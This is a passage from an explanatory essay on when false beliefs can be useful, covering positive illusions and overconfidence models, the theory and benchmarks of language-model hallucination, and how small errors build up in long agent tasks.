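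The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others, because a liar who believes her own lie gives no sign of lying. But someone who convinces herself, as well as others, that food is in the wrong place can't find it either. McKay and Dennett knew of no direct evidence for the theory. In a study that McKay worked on, strangers met briefly and then played a game that depended on trust. When they could double the stakes with one partner, they were less likely to choose people who scored high on self-deception.

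A placebo, such as a sugar pill, can help a patient who believes it is medicine. Nicholas Humphrey proposes that the body holds back defences that use a lot of its resources until it has signs that help has arrived. McKay and Dennett conclude that the pill triggers a system that evolved to respond to real help, so the false belief is not itself an adaptation. The belief could still be useful to the patient. But it may not have to be false. In a 2010 study by Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues, patients with irritable bowel syndrome who were given pills openly described as placebos reported more relief than patients who got no pills.

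A useful false belief also has to survive correction. People who wear glasses that turn the world upside down make many mistakes at first, but adjust within days. McKay and Dennett argue that a mind would learn to discount any regular falsehood in the same way, unless the part of the mind that received it couldn't check where it came from. Other people may also protect a false belief. *Benign folie à deux* (2010), a commentary on McKay and Dennett's article, argues that those around a person help to create and maintain her flattering beliefs about herself.

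### Positive illusions

McKay and Dennett think that only these flattering beliefs, which psychologists call positive illusions, meet all their conditions. In 1988 Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown reviewed evidence that most people think too highly of themselves, overestimate their control over events and are too optimistic about the future. They argued that such illusions are part of good mental health and help people keep working towards difficult goals.

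Most drivers think they are better than average, including drivers who have been in hospital after an accident. In one study, 95% of people rated their partners above average, and in another, 86% of parents thought their child had more good qualities than the average child. McKay and Dennett suggest that these illusions about family help couples stay together and look after their children.

McKay and Dennett also cite studies of health, including one that followed gay men in the late 1980s who had been diagnosed with AIDS about a year earlier. Two-thirds had died by the end of the study. Men who scored high on realistic acceptance of death typically died nine months earlier than men who scored low, even after the researchers adjusted for age, symptoms and several other factors. McKay and Dennett take this as evidence that the false hope itself helped, perhaps by reducing the body's response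 to stress.

The study can't establish this, because men who accepted death may have noticed a decline that the researchers' measures missed. McKay and Dennett also mention a study in which women who coped with breast cancer through denial were more likely to stay free of the disease. But a 2002 review by Mark Petticrew and colleagues found little consistent evidence that the way patients cope with cancer affects survival or recurrence.

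Some apparent illusions may not be false beliefs. Cokely and Feltz (2010) object that most drivers can be better than average. If nine drivers have no accidents and a tenth has ten, the average is one, and nine of the ten drivers do better than that. McKay and Dennett reply that people also overrate themselves on traits whose scores are less lopsided. Flanagan (2010), in *"Can do" attitudes*, argues that some positive illusions are hopes or attitudes rather than beliefs. A tennis player can hope to win and correctly believe that she can. But as McKay and Dennett point out, if both players believe that they will win, one of them has a false belief.

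The commentators disagreed about how far the argument should go. Millikan (2010), in *It is likely misbelief never has a function*, doubts that even positive illusions qualify, although McKay and Dennett rely on her account of what it means for an organ to work properly. Cokely and Feltz think useful false beliefs are much more common than the article suggests. Wilson and Lynn (2010) also think minds rely heavily on false beliefs, but find the case for positive illusions weak.

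Later research provides better evidence that the illusions exist than that they are beneficial. In 2020 Ethan Zell and colleagues combined the results of many studies and confirmed that people tend to rate themselves above average. Haselton and Nettle had cited experiments in which depressed people, unlike others, didn't overestimate their control over events. When Amelia Dev and colleagues repeated the best-known of these experiments in 2022, they didn't find that depressed people were more accurate.

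In 2019 Sarah Humberg and colleagues compared people's opinions of their own abilities with more objective measures. People with high opinions of themselves were better adjusted, whether or not those opinions were accurate, and overrating oneself brought no clear extra benefit. This fits McKay and Dennett's view that when positive illusions help, it isn't because they are false. A parent who thinks her child is unusually clever may look after the child better, whether or not the belief is true. But if the child is average, the parent can only get this benefit by being wrong.

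### Overconfidence in contests

Dominic Johnson and James Fowler published a model in 2011 in which overconfidence can spread through a population. Each of two contestants claims a prize if he thinks he is the stronger. If only one claims it, he gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, the fight harms them both, and the stronger wins.

For example, suppose everyone misjudges a rival's strength by 10 points, too high or too low with equal chance. Most contestants know their own strength, but one overrates himself by 10 points. The table shows how this changes his behaviour; r is the value of the prize and c is the cost of a fight.

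| Rival's real strength | How often an accurate contestant claims | How often the overconfident one claims | Average result of each extra claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 points weaker | always | always | no extra claims |
| 0–10 points weaker | half the time | always | r − c/2 |
| 0–10 points stronger | half the time | half the time | no extra claims |
| 10–20 points stronger | never | half the time | −c |

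Overconfidence makes a contestant claim the prize more often. This helps him against slightly weaker rivals, whom an accurate contestant sometimes wrongly avoids. Half of these rivals stay out and he beats the rest, so each extra claim gains him r − c/2 on average, where r is the value of the prize and c is the harm he suffers in a fight. Overconfidence hurts him against much stronger rivals, who always fight and win, so each extra claim against them loses him c. If all these differences in strength are equally common, he makes equal numbers of both kinds of extra claim. Overconfidence then benefits him overall when r − c/2 is greater than c, which means the prize must be worth more than 1.5 times the harm from a fight.

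If fighting reduces a contestant's payoff by 2, overconfidence is beneficial when the prize is worth 4 but not when it is worth 2. If the prize is worth less than a third of the loss from fighting, underconfidence is better than accuracy. Overconfidence is also harmful if everyone can see exactly how strong everyone else is, since it then only leads to fights with stronger rivals. Once all the contestants overrate themselves by 10 points, overrating oneself even more has the same effect.

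But a contestant with an accurate view of his own strength could get the same results by claiming the prize whenever his rival looked less than 10 points stronger than him. The model therefore shows when a bold rule is beneficial, but not that the contestant needs a false belief. He might need one if his confidence frightened rivals away, but in this model they respond only to his strength as they see it.

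### Does fitness beat truth?

Donald Hoffman, Chetan Prakash and colleagues make the much broader claim that natural selection generally favours perceptions that don't match the world. Their "fitness beats truth" theorem compares two ways of choosing between options. A "truth" agent works out the most probable state of the world behind each perception and chooses the option whose most probable state has the highest reward. A "fitness" agent chooses the option with the highest average reward across all the possible states.

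Suppose an animal can drink from a red pool or a green one. The red pool has a 60% chance of holding fresh water, worth 5 points, and a 40% chance of holding stagnant water, worth nothing. The green pool certainly holds muddy water, worth 4. The truth agent assumes that the red pool is fresh and chooses it, for an average of 3 points. The fitness agent chooses the green pool and gets 4.

According to the theorem, if rewards are assigned to states of the world at random, the probability that the fitness agent does strictly better is at least (N − 3)/(N − 1), where N is the number of different perceptions the agents can have. This lower bound is about 78% for 10 perceptions and 98% for 100.

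The truth agent does badly because it ignores every possibility except the most probable one. An agent with accurate credences would know that the red pool had a 40% chance of being stagnant, and would choose the green pool without believing anything false. The theorem therefore shows that treating the most likely answer as certain can harm an agent, but it doesn't show that accuracy is harmful.

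Another objection is that real rewards aren't random. The theorem gives equal weight to a world where similar amounts of water have similar effects on an animal and one where three litres are good for it, four are deadly and five are good again. In reality, an animal that knows how much water there is can usually infer a lot about the water's value to it. Animals also use the same perceptions for different purposes. An animal that sees only "good to drink" or "bad to drink" can't tell whether a pool is deep enough to hide in. In 2022 Marlene Berke and colleagues published simulations in which accurate perceptions evolved when agents had to use them for many different goals.

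### False beliefs that hold a community together

Taner Edis and Maarten Boudry distinguish between excusable false beliefs, which are worth tolerating because the truth would be too hard to find or to live with, and defensible ones, which bring benefits of their own. They look for defensible beliefs mainly in religion and nationalism, where a shared falsehood may hold a community together and a member who gives it up may suffer serious consequences.

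Their distinction roughly matches the difference between beliefs that are "necessary" because correcting them would take too much effort and beliefs that are "necessary" because they are useful, but the same belief can be both. Suppose a villager believes a false story about how her village was founded. If she keeps the belief because checking it would take months in an archive, it is excusable. If the story also makes neighbours help each other, it may be defensible. She may not have to believe the story to get this benefit, though, since people can enjoy a founding story together while knowing that it is a legend. She needs the belief only if her neighbours demand sincerity and can tell when she is pretending.

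It is also hard to adopt a false belief for its benefits. The forum essay *In Defence of False Beliefs* imagines Gina, who believes that a benevolent being called Galactus watches over her, and Lucius, who doesn't. They make almost the same decisions, but Gina is happier. One reader objected that an invented example isn't evidence about real people, and another that people can't choose to have false beliefs only when they help. A teenager who wrongly believes that a classmate loves him may be happy for a while, but he may behave in ways that drive her away. A person would already have to know the truth to know which false beliefs were safe.

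### When the belief itself has to be inaccurate

A cautious or bold rule can't replace an inaccurate belief if the believer's confidence directly changes what happens. Suppose an athlete's chance of winning is 0.2 plus half of her credence that she will win. If her credence is 0.4, her chance is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so her belief is accurate. If her credence is 0.8, her chance rises to 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, so she is overconfident but more likely to win. Correcting her overconfidence would lower her chance of winning.

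An athlete who tries harder because she overestimates her chances is the clearest case in which inaccuracy helps, but the benefit depends on how her mind works. An agent that tried equally hard whatever it expected would have a fixed chance of winning and could estimate it accurately. It could decide whether to try by comparing the expected gain with the cost. If success is worth $100 and an attempt costs $10, a 20% chance is enough to make the attempt worthwhile. A person who gives up whenever she expects to fail may need an illusion to keep going, but a designer can leave this trait out of an artificial agent. If the agent learned from human writing, its designer would have to test whether it had picked up the trait.

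Confidence can also help people persuade others. In a 2019 experiment by Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele, people took an intelligence test, and some then learned that they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well. These people became more confident about their results than the rest, and greater confidence made people more persuasive. This is better evidence than McKay and Dennett had for Trivers's theory that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others, although it doesn't show that self-deception evolved for this reason.

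In a commentary on McKay and Dennett's article, Joshua Ackerman, Jenessa Shapiro and Jon Maner argue that pessimistic beliefs can also influence other people. A woman who underestimates a man's commitment may lead him to try harder to win her over. She could judge him accurately and get the same result by asking for more evidence of commitment, unless he could tell that she was already convinced.

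These benefits depend on other people inferring someone's real beliefs from her behaviour. An artificial agent that could hide its credences could seem more confident than it was without holding false beliefs, but it would be deceiving people. If it reported its credences honestly, it would sometimes lose to an overconfident rival because its audience trusted the rival too much. The audience could correct this by checking how often each had been right.

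## False statements by language models: accuracy against breadth

Some of the answers language models give are fluent, specific and false. Researchers call these hallucinations. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

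### What a false answer shows about belief

Three different dates are poor evidence that the model had a false belief. A language model gives each possible next word a probability and draws one at random, so a model with no information about a birthday may write a different date each time. Such a model is guessing, with a credence of about 1/365 in each date. The case for a false outright belief would be stronger if the model gave the same wrong date every time, rated it as very probable, and used it to work out Kalai's age.

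Some philosophers doubt that language models have beliefs about things like birthdays. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that training teaches models only to predict words, so any beliefs they have are about which words tend to occur together. That conclusion doesn't follow from the training alone, because a frog's perceptions can be about flies even though natural selection favored frogs only for leaving offspring.

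Another approach is to ask whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict its behavior. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a hidden-role game was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

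For each case, the models answered 16 separate questions. One answer was a probability, two were ratings on a five-step scale, and 13 were decisions, such as whether to vote a player out of the game. Smolin and Wilder tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. If a model has such a belief, an observer who works out the number from some answers should be able to predict the others.

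For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Predictions for weak models were much less accurate. For the best models, the answer to the one question about probability had more than 90% of the predictive value of all the other answers together. It therefore seems reasonable to measure a capable model's credence by asking it how likely something is.

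Weaker models were also more sensitive to wording. Suppose a model should act if the probability of an event is above one in three. An experimenter can state that threshold directly, offer a bet that gains 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't, or explain that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm. All three call for the same decision, but weaker models often needed a higher probability to take the bet. The strongest models showed almost no difference between wordings.

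A model's credence can also vary from one run to the next. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and, after each piece of reasoning, asked repeatedly for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. The same model may therefore assign a fairly high probability that a player is the werewolf in one run and a low probability in another.

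These results cover only single decisions about yes-or-no questions, and Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all of them and still deny that models believe anything. The number they infer is also a credence (a degree of confidence), not an outright belief. But a state that predicts a model's decisions is useful to know about when deciding how far to rely on the model, whether or not that state counts as a belief.

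Researchers also disagree about whether beliefs must be mostly accurate. The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein include accuracy among their criteria for belief in language models. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) studied subjective questions, where nobody can check accuracy, and relied on coherence and consistency instead. If belief requires accuracy, a model must be right about much of a subject before anyone can say it has a false belief about the rest.

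### Why true training text still leads to false statements

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which further training turns into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model can be expected to write some falsehoods even if every statement in its training text is true.

They compare writing statements with labelling them as valid or invalid. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are true ones from the same source as the training text, and the other half are a random selection of plausible falsehoods. Any base model can serve as a labeller. If there are E plausible falsehoods, a statement counts as "valid" when the model would write it with a probability above 1/E, and as "invalid" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

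rate of false statements ≥ 2 × labelling error rate − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model writes statements labelled "valid" and how often those statements occur in the source.

Suppose the source mentions the birthdays of 1,000 people, all equally often, so there are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. The model has learned 800 of the birthdays and has no information about the other 200. Like its source, it writes about each person once in every 1,000 statements. For each of the 200 people, it gives each of the 365 possible statements a probability of 1/365,000. This is just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so all of these statements are labelled "invalid", including the 200 true ones.

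The labels are therefore wrong for a fifth of the true statements and none of the false ones, an error rate of 10% on the whole test. Statements labelled "valid" make up 80% of both the model's output and the source, so δ is zero. The formula gives a minimum rate of false statements of 20% − 0.3%, or 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9%, because the model writes about the 200 people a fifth of the time and nearly always picks the wrong date.

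The model could avoid these errors by writing only about the other 800 people. All its statements would then be "valid", compared with only 80% of those in the source. This would raise δ to 20%, and the formula would no longer require any errors. But pretraining heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to text that occurs in the source, so a model that left out 200 of the 1,000 people would do badly.

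Kalai and colleagues call a model calibrated if δ is small. This differs from the usual requirement that confidence match how often an agent is right. An assistant that answers "I don't know" about the 200 people can be perfectly calibrated in the usual sense but is badly calibrated in theirs, because its source doesn't give that answer.

Nobody has a list of the facts that a real training text leaves out, but a method that goes back to Turing can estimate how common they are. Suppose a text contains 100 million statements about birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday it mentions only once. If one of those 20 million statements were removed, the rest of the text would not mention that person's birthday. So about 20% of further statements from the same source should be about people whose birthdays the text never mentions.

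For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model's rate of false statements must be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. The exact bound is lower, to allow for chance. With 100 million statements and a share of 20%, it guarantees an error rate of at least 18% (with 99% probability), but with one million statements it guarantees only 8%. They also describe a calibrated method that would be wrong no more than about 20% of the time in the larger case, so the bound can't be much higher. The number of facts the model saw once indicates how much it never saw, and the model can still get the facts it saw once right.

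Kalai and Santosh Vempala published an earlier form of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which didn't allow for questions or "I don't know" answers. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework treats anything its source could contain as a fact. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it wrote something that isn't in Wikipedia, even something true.

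Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. A calibrated base model learns to give that answer as often as its training text does, but not necessarily when the model itself lacks the information.

Other errors come from weaknesses in the model. In the 1980s, many language models predicted each word from only the two words before it. Such a model can't reliably complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind", because it uses only the words "out of". If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. More recently, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, spelled out the word and found one. Better models can avoid errors like these, but no model can work out an arbitrary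 birthday it has never seen.

Some false statements by a base model that has to imitate its source therefore result from limited data and need not involve false beliefs. In the example, the model correctly follows its evidence by giving each possible date for an unknown birthday the same small probability. The falsehood appears only when the model has to write down one of those dates.

### Grading that rewards guessing

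Later training could teach a model to decline questions it can't answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that this only partly succeeds because of how developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing someone's birthday therefore has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while admitting ignorance has none. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined marked answers only as right or wrong, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for "I don't know".

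"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question state a confidence level t, and that a wrong answer lose t/(1 − t) points. In the threshold rule for belief, W/(R + W), setting R to 1 and W to t/(1 − t) gives t, so a model gains on average only from answers that are more likely than t to be right. When t is 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 95% sure then gains 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 points on average by answering. One that is 80% sure loses 1 point on average, so it should say that it doesn't know.

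The scoring rule can change which of two models ranks higher. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions that do not mention a penalty for wrong answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of them correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The table shows their scores per 100 questions under different penalties.

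| Points lost for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 22 | 24 |
| 1 | 50% | −4 | −51 |
| 3 | 75% | −56 | −201 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, o4-mini scores slightly higher than the newer model. For every hundred questions, it answered 51 more, getting 2 more right and 49 more wrong. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, even the more cautious newer model would have scored higher by declining every question, because only 46% of its answers were right.

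A model might do better if the question stated the penalty for a wrong answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answers a question twice, compares the answers, and declines if they disagree. When the questions didn't state a penalty, this method reduced the number of wrong answers but also the number of right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated how an answer would be scored, the method improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero, where the models used the comparison to choose the better answer instead of declining.

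The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. Kalai and colleagues report that with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero when they used only their first answers. With a penalty of 9, a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure, but fewer than 90% of each model's answers were right. The models' credences may have been too high, or they may have had reasonable credences and failed to apply the rule. Asking for a probability with each answer, as Smolin and Wilder did, would help to distinguish these explanations.

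The experiment supports the claim that ordinary scoring discourages caution. It doesn't show how much of today's hallucination is due to scoring, because the models had already finished their training. A more direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with a penalty for wrong answers and one without.

### Valid statements and varied ones

A model can also avoid errors by keeping to a narrow range of safe statements. Computer scientists study this in a game called language generation in the limit, in which a "language" is any infinite set of strings. The learner has a list of possible languages, one of which is true. It sees strings from the true language one at a time, and every string in that language eventually appears. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, it produces only strings that belong to the true language and that it hasn't yet seen.

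In 1967 E. Mark Gold showed that a learner often can't work out which language is the true one, however many examples it sees. In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved that it can still learn to produce valid strings, for any list of languages that can be numbered one, two, three and so on. But Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) note in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that this method loses variety. It first produces a wide range of strings, including invalid ones, then narrows that range until its strings are valid. Researchers call this loss of variety mode collapse.

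Validity and breadth can conflict. Suppose, for example, that the true language is either all integers or all integers from some starting point upwards. The learner doesn't know which, and the lowest number it has seen is −50. It can always produce a valid new number by choosing one higher than any it has seen. But to cover the whole language, it has to decide whether to include −51.

If the language starts at −50, then −51 is invalid, and the learner must eventually stop producing it. But if the language contains all whole numbers, a learner that never goes below the lowest number it has seen will never cover the language, because there will always be lower numbers. No finite set of examples distinguishes the two cases, and no strategy achieves both validity and full coverage for every language on the list.

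Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a wide class of models, including those that predict the next word, faces this conflict between accuracy and breadth for most collections of languages. Breadth means that, as the number of training examples grows, the model becomes almost certain to be able to produce every valid string it hasn't seen. The result assumes that the model sees only valid examples. If the list of languages is finite, the conflict disappears, because enough examples will identify the true language.

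The conflict between validity and breadth also disappears if the learner sees invalid strings labelled as invalid. In the example, the learner can produce any whole number until it learns that some number isn't in the language. If the language starts at −50, the learner will eventually see −51 labelled "invalid" and stop producing numbers below −50. If the language contains all whole numbers, no such label ever appears, and the learner is right to continue. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that labelled examples like these make validity and breadth compatible for every countable list of languages. Feedback on a model's answers after pretraining provides some information of this sort, but it covers only a small part of what a model could write.

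Allowing a learner to make a few errors might also give it more breadth. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies learners that may produce invalid strings at a fixed rate. For every such rate and level of breadth, it finds a collection of languages that a learner can handle at those settings but not at any stricter ones. It leaves open when allowing more errors lets a learner cover more of the language.

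These results apply in the limit, with unlimited examples and often unlimited computing time. They don't establish how many errors a particular model has to make. The learner that only produces higher numbers is also never wrong, so under the theory, errors are necessary only for a learner that has to cover everything.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that any language model a computer can run will hallucinate if people use it as a general problem solver. They represent the truth as a function that gives the right answer to each question, and define hallucination as any difference between the model's answers and that function's. They then use results from learning theory to show that no model can learn every computable function.

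Proofs of this kind usually rely on a diagonal argument. For any model that answers yes-or-no questions, we can define the right answer to each question as the opposite of the model's answer, so the model gets every question wrong. These right answers form a computable function, because a computer can find them by running the model and reversing its output. A more capable model would fail in the same way on a function built from its own answers.

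The argument shows that no single model is right about every possible world. It doesn't follow that a model must often be wrong about the actual world, where the facts don't depend on its answers. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the impossibility result but argues that errors can still be extremely rare.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from Xu and colleagues' theorem that models can't fully correct themselves and so need outside help, such as a search system or human intervention. Such help is often useful, but the theorem is a weak reason for it. A computer can also run a model connected to a search system, so the same argument applies to the combination.

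Kalai and colleagues reply that it is easy to build a model that never hallucinates. It could use a database for a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and answer "I don't know" to everything else. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Xu and colleagues, who count any answer other than the right one as a hallucination, usually including "I don't know". The two groups partly disagree about what "hallucination" means. If it means stating a falsehood, a computable model can avoid it, just as Bastounis and colleagues' program avoids error by saying "I don't know".

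The theorems therefore apply to different models and have different exceptions.

| Result | Models it covers | What they must do | How they can avoid false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | All computable models | Match every computable truth function | Decline to answer |
| Kalai and colleagues | Calibrated base models | Match the frequencies in a text that includes facts they haven't learned | Depart from those frequencies through later training |
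| Kalavasis and colleagues | A wide class of models that learn only from valid examples | Cover the whole language, when the list of possible languages is rich enough | Cover less, or learn from invalid examples too |

The database model avoids errors by answering very few questions, and only if its database is right. A more useful assistant has to answer some questions when it isn't certain. OpenAI correctly writes that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. But an assistant that abstained whenever it had any doubt could answer very little, so in practice developers have to choose how many errors to accept.

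A model also has to detect its own uncertainty, which is sometimes easier for a less capable model. In OpenAI's example, a small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that has learned a little must estimate whether it has learned enough to answer. If the training text repeats a popular misconception, a model may be confident in it and answer wrongly instead of abstaining.

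### What current models get wrong

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by the company Artificial Analysis of how often models give wrong answers when they could have declined. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and declining scores 0, and totals are scaled from −100 to 100. When the test appeared in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero.

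Scores have risen quickly since then. In April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* with 33, and by September GPT-6 Astra led with 44. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy. On the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

Models earn their points in very different ways, which the total score does not show. Artificial Analysis also publishes accuracy, the share of all questions that a model gets right, and what it calls the hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions that the model answers wrongly instead of declining or answering in part. The other figures in the table are calculated from these two and the total scores.

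| Model and date of results | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, October 2026 (revised test) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, October 2026 (revised test) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 were each the most accurate model on the test at the time. Between April and September, the most accurate model's share of wrong answers fell by 13 percentage points. Ten of those points came from more right answers and three from declining to answer more often. When Fable 5.1 didn't answer correctly, it still gave a wrong answer about seven times in ten instead of declining.

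Gemini 4 Carbon answered fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1, but gave far fewer wrong answers. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate on the revised test, at 4%. Since its total score wasn't among the top three, it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

More capable models tend to make fewer errors on a given set of questions, largely because they have more of the answers. They are not necessarily more likely to decline when they lack one. An earlier copy of Artificial Analysis's results lists the very small model MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model can have a low rate without having many answers, since one that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

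How often a model declines to answer seems to depend on how its developer trains it to use its uncertainty, as well as on how well it can reason. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, o1-mini and o1-preview, which reason before they answer, declined more questions than comparable models that answer without reasoning first. OpenAI suggested that reasoning may help a model recognise when it lacks an answer. But o4-mini also reasons before it answers, and it declined only 1% of the same kind of questions.

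Which model is more reliable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. On the revised test, Fable 5.1 scores higher than Gemini 4 Carbon if a wrong answer loses less than about half a point. With a penalty of 3 points, Carbon scores about 45 and Fable about 2. With a penalty of 9, Carbon scores about 18 and Fable about −130. A researcher looking for leads that she can check in a few seconds might prefer Fable, because it finds more of the right answers. A pharmacist who asks about a dose and has no time to check the answer would be better off with Carbon, which declines to answer more often.

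## How reliable an agent must be on long tasks

A pharmacist who asks a language model about one dose needs only one correct answer. An agent that plans a trip or repairs a program may take hundreds of steps, such as looking up a date or changing a file, and later steps rely on the results of earlier ones. If a single wrong step ruins the task, even an agent that gets almost every step right will often fail.

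### How small errors accumulate

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it has to get all n steps right, it succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes a 10-step task 90% of the time, a 100-step task 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. For an even chance of completing 1,000 steps, it would need about 99.93% accuracy per step, which is an error rate of about one in 1,400 steps. For a 99% chance, it would need an error rate of about one in 100,000 steps.

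An agent can't avoid this by holding credences instead of outright beliefs. If it is 99% confident of each of 100 steps, and its confidence is accurate, it will still fail 63% of the time. But unlike an agent that treats every step as certain, it can work out beforehand that it will probably fail.

People make mistakes much more often than once in 1,400 steps, but they still finish long projects because they notice and correct many of them. If an agent makes an error with probability e at each step and corrects a share c of its errors, its rate of uncorrected errors is e × (1 − c). The table shows how often an agent that is right on 99% of steps completes a task.

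| Steps | No checking | Repairs 90% of errors | Repairs 99% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

If an agent cuts the rate of errors it leaves uncorrected tenfold, it can do tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. It can do this either by making a tenth as many errors or by catching and fixing nine in ten.

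These figures assume that checking introduces no errors. A check that also wrongly changes 1% of the correct steps would add about one error per 100 steps, slightly more than it removes. A second check may not help. Two checks that each catch 90% of errors leave 1% of them if they miss errors independently, but 10% if they miss the same ones. For example, someone who misreads a 7 as a 1 while adding a column will probably misread it again on a second try and get the same wrong total.

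How often an agent checks its work also matters. Suppose it has a 1% chance of error at each step, and a perfect test shows whether its work so far is right but not where any error is. After a failed test, it must redo everything since the last successful one. If it tests only at the end of a 100-step task, it needs 2.7 attempts on average, or about 270 steps. If it tests every ten steps, it needs about 111 steps. For a 1,000-step task, the average is about 23 million steps with a single test at the end and 1,106 with a test every ten steps.

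### When errors are not independent

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at any other. Steps that rely on the same source tend to be right or wrong together, like the 100 beliefs taken from one map. One error can also cause others, as when an agent writes a wrong figure in its notes and uses it in every later calculation.

Some tasks are also harder than others for the same agent. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports results on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in every attempt at about a third of these tasks, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually makes six attempts at each task. If every attempt had an independent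 50% chance of success, all six would have the same result on only about one task in 32.

An agent with an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once in six attempts 98% of the time, so retrying is useful if the agent can recognise a good result. Retrying doesn't help with tasks the agent always fails, but a user who knows which tasks those are can give them to someone else.

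### What slightly inaccurate credences can cost

So far each step has been either right or wrong. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies an agent that always chooses the plan with the best expected results according to its credences, when those credences are slightly wrong. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, each step counts 1% less than the last, and the total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

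Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the probability the agent gives to any event at the next step is within ε of the correct one. Tětek and colleagues prove that it loses at most

2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

compared with the best possible plan.

The formula reflects the same accumulation of small errors. After t steps, the probability that what happens differs from what the agent predicted can be as high as 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1%, the agent's estimate of a plan's value can therefore be wrong by about nine units. The loss can be twice as large, because the agent may underrate the best plan and overrate a worse one. For example, if it estimates that a plan worth 60 and a plan worth 42 are both worth 51, it may choose the worse plan and lose 18.

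Random errors might seem less harmful, since they should sometimes cancel out. Tětek and colleagues show that an agent whose probabilities are each too high or too low by ε at random can still lose

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/8))

on average. The table compares the two results for γ = 0.99.

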